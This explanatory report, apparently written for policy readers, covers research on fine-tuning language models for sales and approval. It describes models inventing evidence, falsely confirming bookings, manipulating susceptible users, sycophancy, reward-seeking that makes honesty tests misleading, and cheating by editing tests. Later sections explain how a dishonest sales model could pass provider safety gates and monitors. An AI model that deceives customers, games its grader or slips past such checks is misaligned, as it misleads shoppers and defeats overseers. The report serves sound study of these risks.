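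The setting does favour the liar. The juror's instructions stated that the prosecutor might leave things out but that any evidence presented was "always true". A juror who believes this has no reason to question a surprising video, and real shoppers are often more suspicious. But a shopper who asks a broadband company's chatbot about the company's minimum contract term is in much the same position, because the shopper expects the company to know and usually has no other information.

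The habit also spread to a task the models had never trained on. Wei and colleagues had them play a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. The seller knew the truth about five features, such as whether the house had a garage and whether it was quiet. After training only on trials, both models invented considerably more about the house, and the 8B model's fabrications more than doubled. A business that rewards its chatbot for closing sales can't assume the effects will stay in sales conversations.

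To find out what the reward favoured, the researchers labelled 8,800 transcripts for 42 persuasion strategies, of which they considered 31 legitimate and 11 misaligned. They then calculated how closely the use of each strategy went along with the juror's final belief:

adjusted correlation = Corr(x − expected x, y − expected y)

Here x is 1 if the strategy appears in a transcript and 0 if it doesn't, and y is the juror's final probability of guilt. The expected values account for the case, the model and the prompt. Without them, a strategy could look effective merely because the model used it in cases with strong evidence. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies with the highest correlations. Logical argument and anchoring, which means giving the juror an early reference point, also had high correlations.

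The model could have earned high rewards by arguing honestly. But the reward did not depend on honesty, so training could amplify whatever the model found first. These results are correlations and don't prove that a particular lie persuaded the juror, but they fit the broadband example well.

The AI judge that did the labelling was the same Qwen model that played the juror. Doctoral students agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 transcripts, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. Still, judging whether a list of evidence contains a surveillance video takes much less discretion than judging whether a sales pitch is deceptive, and an increase from one to six is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

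It isn't clear why this effect is so much larger than El and Zou's. Their models wrote a single paragraph, while the prosecutor made three arguments of about 500 words each. El and Zou trained for a single pass over the winning pitches, and their shoppers were not told to believe what they read. No experiment has separated these factors. Amazon's reinforcement fine-tuning is closer to Wei and colleagues' method, though, so El and Zou's low rates should not reassure a customer who uses it.

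### False claims that the model accepts as true

If lying means asserting something one knows to be false, a model that invents evidence may not be lying. Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models, which had the evidence list, whether each claim was a true fact about the case. They asked the question on its own in one version of the test and, in the other, during the trial, just before the point where the false claim had first appeared.

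The claims that models invented later in training were easier to recognise as false, but when given the same set of false claims, models from later in training accepted more of them as true. All the models did worse in the middle of a trial. Some of what looks like deceit was therefore error. The distinction makes no difference to a shopper who relied on the claim, but it matters to anyone testing the model, because asking the model whether its own statements are true becomes less reliable as training continues, when the answer is more important.

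*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, a benchmark that excludes false claims that a model makes out of ignorance. A customer-service model first answers a neutral question, such as whether a certain person is entitled to a refund to their card. If it answers correctly, it then handles that person's request under a private business objective that favours keeping the money. The model is not instructed to lie. If it makes a false claim anyway, for instance by inventing a rule about opened packages, the benchmark counts that as a lie.

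In KnownLieBench's own training experiments, no reward that favoured the business increased lying by more than could be due to chance. This is the strongest evidence against the view that commercial rewards inevitably produce liars. The disagreement with Wei and colleagues may be partly about definition, since the benchmark's main measure covers only cases in which the model has shown that it knows the right answer. Another possible reason is that the simulated person in KnownLieBench can look up both the policy and their own record, whereas the Old Bailey juror could look up nothing. If that explains the difference, the risk is greatest for claims that a shopper cannot practically check before buying.

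### Users who are easier to mislead

An average rate of dishonesty can also obscure which users are lied to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, with new conversations and ratings in each round.

In one of their tasks, the user asked the model to book a flight or something else, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model told them about the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Like the broadband chatbot's promise of free cancellation, the false confirmation pleases the user at the moment that counts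 for training.

The researchers then tested what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. In therapy-like conversations, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most responded well to sound advice, but 2% gave better ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could do the same when the text didn't describe them as gullible, so any detail that correlated with higher ratings for encouragement was enough.

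A shop often knows more about its visitors than this model did, such as what they bought before and how they respond to discounts. If a few visitors buy whenever they hear that stock is running out, a model trained on purchases could learn to say so only to them. If they made up 2% of users, someone who checked 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing none of theirs.

On public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' scores on these tests without removing much of the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also used an AI filter to remove harmful conversations before training.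 In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

These users were simulations too, mostly played by another copy of the same small Llama model. Williams and colleagues admit that the ratings don't represent real users in every setting, but argue that their result requires only a small minority to behave this way. That is a reasonable defence of the 2% experiment, but a weaker one of the tasks in which every user was susceptible. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version, so it isn't limited to one small model. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince evaluators that its wrong answers are right.

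### Approval from real users

Meta has trained a much larger model on reactions from the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the hearts that people can attach to replies from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers warn that retention itself is much harder to model.

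They trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The helpfulness score fell in both versions, and fell further at the higher weight. The safety score fell by a similar amount in both.

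The chatbot became more cheerful and, when training weighted hearts too heavily, began to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so the sign-off earned hearts without making the chatbot more useful. The heart predictor also gave justified refusals lower scores, since few people reward a chatbot for turning them down. These behaviors aren't lies, and the helpfulness and safety scores don't separate false claims from other faults. But they show that a model of this size, trained on real people's reactions and with safety as an explicit goal, will still exploit an approval signal.

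The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the company's early assessment, not a controlled experiment, and it doesn't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused. In its first statement, reposted on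 its developer forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' approval. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees who said that OpenAI had compared several versions of the update, and that people were more likely to come back daily to the one it released.

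OpenAI trained several models, measured which one brought people back, and released that one, so retention influenced the result even though OpenAI's account doesn't list it as a reward. Any business can do the same by testing ten versions of a sales chatbot and keeping the one that brought in the most revenue last week. Inspecting the grader would reveal nothing wrong, because the conversion metric is used only to choose between versions.

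Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the thumbs-up reward, since the withdrawn update was the default for only a few days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the version that replaced it was also too flattering.

### Real sales and the largest models

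The evidence from real users concerns approval, and much less is known about training on real sales. Meta's AdLlama learned from real clicks, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether its advertisements were true. Javo's makers counted unsupported claims, but they had trained their model to avoid them, so their trial can't show the effect of training on sales data alone. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) describes a sales agent whose developers drew on 31,000 real business conversations and tuned a simulated buyer on 10,000 more. An AI judge, rather than real buyers, scored the agent's conversion and regulatory compliance in generated conversations.

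None of these studies trained one of today's strongest models on actual purchases and compared its false claims before and after. The largest model Wei and colleagues trained on the Old Bailey cases was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which showed the same pattern as the smaller ones. Tests of stronger models before any such training had mixed results. KnownLieBench tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, across eight service areas. Under a business incentive alone, some rarely made false claims, while others made them in several areas. Wei and colleagues also cite an Andon Labs test in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies to get better prices when negotiating with suppliers.

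A stronger model might well be better at sticking to a product description, but it might also be better at working out which false claims a shopper will never check. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective. The companies best placed to test this are those with both a frontier model and millions of sales conversations.

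## Safety losses from ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a broadband company's chatbot in two ways. The chatbot may start lying about the contract, as models trained to persuade lied about evidence. It may also lose safeguards unrelated to broadband. Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a weapon, but the fine-tuned chatbot may answer them. The company never asked for this change and won't discover it by reading sales conversations.

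Lying and failing to refuse dangerous requests need separate tests, because a model can pass one and fail the other. Testers can find the lies by comparing the chatbot's claims with the contract, but they will only find the missing refusals by making dangerous requests.

### Harmless training data

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Training on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, made the models comply with most harmful requests. So did training on 10 to 100 examples that only made the models more obedient, and content filters didn't flag those examples. Popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened refusals, but less. Their Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), warned that customers could compromise a model's safety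 without meaning to.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of dangerous requests that the model answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The researchers also tried first training Llama on about 10,000 extra examples of refusals, and it then answered none of the dangerous requests. Training it on the 100 Alpaca examples after that raised the share to 59.6%.

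Those runs updated all of the model's weights. A cheaper method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. With LoRA, Llama answered only 2.4% of the dangerous requests after training on 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%, so a company that checked only whether its chatbot still worked well might not have noticed the loss of safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school maths problems also substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

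None of these experiments used sales conversations, but transcripts of helpful salespeople contain few refusals, so there is little reason to expect them to be safer training data than Alpaca. Model size is a bigger unknown, because the open-weight models in the 2026 experiments had at most eight billion parameters, while Tinker's customers can train far larger ones. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models are as fragile.

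### Why one test result is weak evidence

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how reliably researchers can measure these losses. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar collection, using about 14,600 examples from each. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five passes through the data. These runs, together with some on Llama's own answers, produced 150 checkpoints.

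The researchers then gave the models 440 requests for harmful content, and an AI judge decided whether each model had complied. Compliance rose substantially for both models with both datasets, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed used in training. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, compliance was 73% or 82% depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests with the same data and settings.

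A single model can also answer the same request differently, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. One checkpoint twice received the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students. It produced a reprimand of the user the first time and xenophobic abuse the second. More randomness in word choice raised Llama's average compliance but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

A provider might test each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it, and block any that complies with more than a fixed share of dangerous requests. A model close to the limit passes or fails by chance. If its chance of passing is one in two, a customer who trains three versions with different seeds has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one through. Businesses often retrain a model several times to improve it, so this can happen without any attempt to cheat. The problem mainly affects smaller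 safety losses, because a jump in compliance from 6% to 75% would be obvious in any single run.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models in their experiment as instruction-tuned, but link to the versions that Meta and Mistral published without such training. Those versions probably had fewer safeguards to lose than a commercial chatbot, which is a weakness of the experiment.

Fraser and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and it complied with fewer harmful requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI had added protections. But when the trained model did comply, it sometimes produced threats and crude insults that they had not seen from the original. A provider whose pass mark was based only on the number of refusals would have missed this.

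### Emergent misalignment

Training on bad examples can change a model's behaviour even when nobody asks it for anything dangerous. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions about unrelated subjects, such as power and society. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later studies produced it by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

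The effect also occurs in larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The damage is usually uneven, though. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as varying from one test question to another, so a short list of questions could miss it.

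*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bad examples also make models dishonest. It used MASK, a benchmark that first checks what a model accepts as true with a neutral question, then gives it a reason to say something else. In one case, a model told customers that a product was healthy, although the model accepted that an investigation had found harmful substances in it.

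Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.9 for honesty on one part of the MASK benchmark after training on correct maths answers, but 34.3 after training on wrong ones. For medical answers, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. Wrong answers did not always reduce honesty; for example, the wrong maths answers did not reduce it on the part of MASK about disinformation. Still, a business could make its chatbot more likely to lie to customers by training it on wrong answers about an unrelated subject.

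### Occasional false claims in sales data

Most collections of sales transcripts probably contain some false claims. In El and Zou's sales experiment, the AI judge flagged about 1% to 4% of the models' pitches as misleading. Hu and colleagues tested shares of false data in this range, but they used false medical advice mixed into ordinary instruction data.

When 1% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% from its original level, and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 8%. On DeceptionBench, which measures how often a model's answers contradict its own reasoning, 2% bad examples raised Qwen's deception rate from 18.9% to 22.8%. The percentages imply that the benchmark has about 180 cases, so this increase came from about seven answers. Llama's deception rate did not clearly rise until 30% of the examples were bad. Both models scored as well as before on maths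 and coding tests, so ordinary quality checks would not have revealed any change.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai laboratory where Hu also worked, repeated the medical test on four larger models. With 1% bad examples, the rate of dishonest answers was still about 30 percentage points higher than before any fine-tuning for Qwen3-235B, and 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B. The clean examples may account for part of these increases. In a separate test, subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones. This is a problem for sellers, whose staff probably exaggerate more often than they lie outright.

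A 1% share of false claims in sales data could therefore plausibly make some models less honest in general, but none of these studies tested sales data. Bad medical advice may also affect a model's general honesty more than false sales claims would, because the model can often detect that the advice is wrong. If a salesperson invents a feature of a watch case, nothing in the transcript shows that the claim is false. The model may then learn only a false fact about watch cases, which would do less damage to its honesty on other subjects. The number of false examples could matter as well as their share. One per cent of Hu and colleagues' 10,000 ordinary examples is 100, but a shop with 2,000 transcripts would have only 20 at the same share.

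Feedback from users can introduce the same problem. Hu and colleagues simulated a therapy chatbot and trained it on the conversations its users rated highest. Some users were biased and approved of harmful behaviour, such as a return to heavy drinking. The deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users and 30.5% when 10% of users were biased. The researchers call this increase noticeable, but it amounts to about four answers, and the rate was only 28.8% when 20% were biased. The evidence is stronger for larger shares of biased users, since the rate reached 33.5% when half were biased and 36.5% when all were.

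Feedback can also make models less safe without changing their weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes giving 11 models a memory of past actions and the feedback on them. In sales scenarios, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 40% to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 0%. The test used only 40 scenarios across four fields, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that newer models differ widely in how readily feedback about what succeeded makes them unsafe.

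### Models that side with the grader

Reinforcement fine-tuning can teach a model bad habits without any false examples. The courtroom models that Wei and colleagues trained later invented more facts when giving nutrition advice. A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever its users or developer want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

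A reward-seeking model is hard to detect because it behaves like an obedient one whenever the grader and the developer want the same thing. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore trained copies of a model on invented articles and memos in which the two wanted different things. They started with an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed.

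Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and received a coding task it could complete by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify reports. They also ran coding tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence generally grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed little.

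This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and a customer's fine-tuning job is far smaller. A closer parallel is a version of gpt-oss-120b, a model customers can train themselves, that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research trained on coding tasks where it could cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much this version's coding style changed when the documents reversed the grader's preference. The average change was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original. A sales grader that can't detect false promises also rewards a kind of cheating, but nobody has repeated this measurement on a model trained with one.

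Current models show related behaviour before any customer trains them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. They also report that the testing organisation METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

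Reward-seeking could make a pre-deployment test misleading. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A provider that tested such a model where honesty obviously earned a good score might conclude that it was fairly honest, but the same model could behave quite differently with shoppers if it had learned that only sales counted.

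### Why the safeguards weaken

One explanation is forgetting, in which new training overwrites safety training. Fraser and colleagues tested this by training Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. Its compliance with harmful requests rose far less than when it was trained on the datasets' original answers, so the damage seems to come mainly from content that is new to the model. Heavy training can cause forgetting. After Guo and colleagues updated all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples, its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

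But forgetting doesn't explain the early losses well. After fine-tuning the model on the 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the rate of dangerous answers back to zero. Ten examples could hardly have retaught the model everything it should refuse. When they copied the final layer's internal state from the safe version into the damaged one, they restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusing. They conclude that the model still recognises dangerous requests, but that this no longer leads it to refuse them.

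Emergent misalignment fits better with shared internal features. If a model represents bad code, bad advice and dishonesty in overlapping ways, training that strengthens one may strengthen the others. Zhang and colleagues found a moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training prompts and test prompts. In the experiment with risky financial data, the researchers took a pattern of activity linked to honesty from the original Llama-3.3-70B and added it to the misaligned version. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and adding the pattern raised it to as much as 79.4%. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%, so lost honesty explains only part of the problem.

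Højmark and colleagues' results support a third explanation, that reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek the grader's approval. The late o3 checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. If o3 had simply forgotten how to be honest, the late checkpoint should have broken more, whatever the documents said. The researchers don't claim that approval is the model's ultimate aim, since it could be a means to some other goal. They expect its influence to vary from task to task.

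## What providers check before and after training

A business that trains a model for sales may not notice that the model has become less honest or less safe, so the provider's or host's checks matter a great deal. OpenAI and Microsoft can catch problems at four points: when the customer uploads training data, when it submits a grader, when the trained model is ready to deploy, and when people talk to it. Their documented checks at each point concentrate on content that would be offensive or dangerous in any business, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, so they may miss a false promise about a broadband contract.

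### Screening the training data

Before training starts, Microsoft checks a customer's data for four kinds of harmful content, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The job fails if the data contains such content above a severity threshold, which customers can't change. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. The evaluation runs in a workspace private to that customer, and Microsoft doesn't store the training data for the evaluation.

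OpenAI screens training files too, but its explanations can be vaguer. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes the error message from a failed GPT-4.1 mini job. It gives two possible reasons: the file has too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it tries to create outputs that would violate them. It doesn't name a category, so the customer had no idea what to fix. The customer had run the data through OpenAI's own moderation model at a very strict setting, which flagged nothing, and had trained GPT-3.5 on the same file without trouble. Another participant complained about paying to develop a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. Other forum readers can't see the files, so they can't tell whether the filter was right.

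When El and Zou fine-tuned GPT-4o mini for *Moloch's Bargain*, OpenAI rejected their election job because it blocks fine-tuning on election-related content. They found "no comparable constraints" on training a model to sell products or attract engagement on social media. OpenAI can therefore refuse a job because of its subject, even if the examples contain nothing hateful or violent.

A similar ban on sales would make little sense, since much honest business writing is meant to sell something. A provider would need to check whether the sales claims are true. In El and Zou's case, it could have checked them using the training data alone, because the model wrote each pitch from a product description. But a broadband company's old chat logs, for example, may contain a salesperson's promise of free cancellation and not the contract that contradicts it, so even a careful filter would have nothing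 to check the promise against.

Reinforcement fine-tuning leaves even less to screen, because the customer uploads prompts instead of replies. The broadband company's file would contain questions such as "Can I cancel at any time?", so screening it would find no false sales claims.

### Reviewing the grader

For such a job, the grader is the evidence of what the customer wants. Microsoft offers one tool that checks whether a grader's configuration is valid before a job runs, and another that runs the grader on sample answers and returns the scores. It also shows the customer the model's replies and their grades at each checkpoint during training. Microsoft introduced this feature because a badly chosen grader, or a model that exploits its grader, could waste a lot of time and money.

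These tools help customers check whether a grader works as they intended. A grader that predicts purchases may be working as intended even when it gives its highest score to a false promise. Microsoft's display of replies and grades would show that promise next to its high score, but a reader would need to know the contract to recognize that the promise is false.

A host could check whether a grader rewards lying by giving it pairs of replies that differ only in whether one claim is true. If the false version regularly scores higher, the reward favours lying. The host wouldn't need to read the grader's code, so the test would also work on a grader that runs at an outside address. The host would need a few facts about the product and permission to send the grader test replies.

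Amazon would be well placed to run such a test because Bedrock graders run inside its systems. Hosts whose customers write their own training code, such as Together AI and Thinking Machines, would need the customer's help to test the reward before training, though they could still test the finished model.

### The deployment gate

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test that OpenAI runs on every completed job. It covers 13 categories:

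- hate, hateful threats, threatening harassment and violence
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- instructions for self-harm, and expressions of an intention to self-harm
- illicit acts and propaganda
- sensitive data and highly sensitive data
- advice that violates OpenAI's policies

None of the categories is named for deception, manipulation or misrepresentation. The "advice" category is vague enough that OpenAI could count a misleading sales pitch under it, but the definition doesn't mention one. "Illicit" covers instructions for illicit acts, such as how to shoplift, and a chatbot that misstates its own company's contract isn't giving such instructions.

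Microsoft's second stage tests the trained model in simulated conversations, using the same four categories as its data screening. Microsoft defines the result of such a safety test as a defect rate:

defect rate = answers above the severity threshold / all answers in the test

For example, if 6 of 200 answers were too violent, the defect rate for violence would be 3%. The two companies differ in what they tell the customer about their checks and in what they keep.

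| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 13 | 4 |
| Reason for blocking a model | Too many failures in a category | Harmful answers above an "acceptable" rate in a category |
| What the customer learns | Which categories failed, with results in the job record | Which categories failed |
| What the company documents keeping | Category results that the customer can retrieve | Only "deployable" or "not deployable" |

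Neither company's description gives the thresholds or the number of test questions, so an outsider can't work out how harmful a model could be and still pass. OpenAI suggests that customers use the failed categories to choose additional training data, and tells them to run their own tests of whether the model suits its purpose. For a sales chatbot, those tests would have to include one for honesty.

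Microsoft's description dates from when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models its customers could train. But in its data privacy documentation for Foundry, whose latest listed change is from October 2025, Microsoft still states that it logs only whether a model passed or failed. If a shopper complained about a model months after its release, Microsoft could not look up how narrowly the model had passed, or by how much an earlier version had failed. It could rerun the test unless the customer had deleted the model, which customers are free to do.

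Harmless models sometimes fail the safety checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. The model failed, although an earlier one trained with the same data, random seed and settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent further failures of this kind, which suggests that the fault was in the test rather than the model, and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying.

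The gates also cover only some models. Microsoft's description names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that a customer who pauses a job can deploy the partly trained model once safety evaluations are complete, but pausing works only for OpenAI's models. Neither document describes a gate for Qwen3 32B or the other open-weight models on Foundry. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a white paper by Microsoft and Nvidia with a shared list of risks, evaluations and controls for businesses that deploy open-weight models.

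The tests that OpenAI requires fine-tuned models to pass don't apply to gpt-oss models that customers train elsewhere. OpenAI will also have no new customer-tuned models to test once its platform stops accepting fine-tuning jobs in January 2027.

### Monitoring in use

After release, a provider or host can check what people ask a model and what it answers. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A business that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, it loses access to the model, usually after seven days. OpenAI also recommends that businesses give each end user a code, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole business. It may currently restrict or block people whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious.

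This system is designed to find end users who ask for something dangerous, but a shopper's harmless question about cancelling a broadband contract can still get a harmful answer.

Microsoft checks answers as well as questions. Its listed default filters for text block hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity or above. They also look for attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and for copyrighted text or code. When a filter blocks something, the customer receives an error naming the category. Customers can adjust the filters. Microsoft has a category for deceptive depictions of political candidates in image generation, but its list for text has no category for deception in politics or sales. Elections therefore have a specific safeguard that sales lack, as was the case with El and Zou's rejected job.

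A separate system looks for patterns of abuse across a customer's use of the service. Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it seems intentional. An AI model normally reviews a sample of the suspicious conversations, and authorised employees may read them if the automated result is too uncertain. If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. This process is reasonable when a customer's end users misbehave, but it works less well when the customer profits from the problem, because Microsoft doesn't describe notifying the end users.

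When a customer trains GPT-5 on Foundry, OpenAI can't do this monitoring itself, because Microsoft assures customers that prompts, answers and training data are not available to OpenAI. OpenAI would therefore not see a false promise even if the model made it thousands of times.

### How the broadband model could pass

Suppose the broadband company trains a model on Foundry with a purchase predictor as the grader. The training data consists of ordinary questions about prices and contracts, so the content screening finds nothing harmful. The grader returns a valid number for each reply, so the job also passes the configuration check.

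Before deploying a fine-tuned model, Microsoft tests whether it can be prompted to produce violent, hateful or sexual content or to encourage self-harm. A model that passes could still falsely tell a shopper, "Yes, you can cancel whenever you like at no cost." The content filters would not block this sentence because it is polite, and the abuse monitoring system would find no pattern of harmful content.

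The model might fail the provider's check if training had weakened its refusals, as it did in the experiments with harmless data. But the failure would only show that the company needed to repair the refusals, which Guo and colleagues did with just ten safety examples. The company could then resubmit the model, and it could pass while still making the false promise about cancellation.

The company in this example hasn't tried to hide anything, but researchers have shown that customers can also deliberately get harmful training past such checks.

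### The size of an honesty test

The gap exists partly because hate and violence are easier to test for than false sales claims. A tester can usually recognise a threat without knowing the business, but needs the contract to tell whether "you can cancel at no cost" is false. Providers could ask for the relevant facts when a customer submits a fine-tuning job for sales. They could also use a standard test in which every fine-tuned model sells the same fictional products from the same descriptions. This would miss false claims the model makes only about the customer's products. But the courtroom models invented facts about a house after training only on criminal trials, so a standard test could catch some of the dishonesty that training causes.

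The test would have to be large, because false claims can be rare both before and after training. The number of answers needed from each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of misleading answers before training and p₂ is the share afterwards. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will wrongly find a change in one in 20 models that haven't changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real change of this size four times out of five.

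| Misleading answers before training | After training | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91% | 1.43% | About 6,700 |
| 2.28% | 2.60% | About 36,500 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | About 280 |

The first two rows use rates from El and Zou's sales experiment for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning and Llama with text feedback. The experiment covered 1,024 products. A test with 1,024 answers from each model would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the increase in Qwen, even if it were real, so the model would usually pass.

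Mistakes by the AI judge further increase the number of answers needed. If the true rates were 0.91% and 1.43%, and the judge also wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, each model would have to produce about 12,500 answers. Asking new questions helps more than repeating old ones, because a model's answers to the same question tend to be similar. Giving both models the same questions can reduce the number somewhat, if both tend to fail on the same ones.

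These numbers are manageable for a large provider. Even an academic study, by Fraser and colleagues, collected 66,000 answers by putting 440 requests to each of 150 checkpoints. A much smaller test would also detect a large increase in lying, like the one in the courtroom experiment. A provider could start with a few hundred answers to catch the worst models, and run the full test only on those trained for conversion metrics. A small shop might struggle to write thousands of different questions about its mattresses, but a language model could write most of them.

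Customers can also run such tests. In November 2026, Microsoft introduced tools that turn a customer's specifications and safety policies into tests scored by an AI judge. The broadband company could use them to check its model's replies against its contract. It would first have to suspect that training for sales might make its model produce false statements, and then be willing to lose some of those sales.

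### Monitoring and confidentiality

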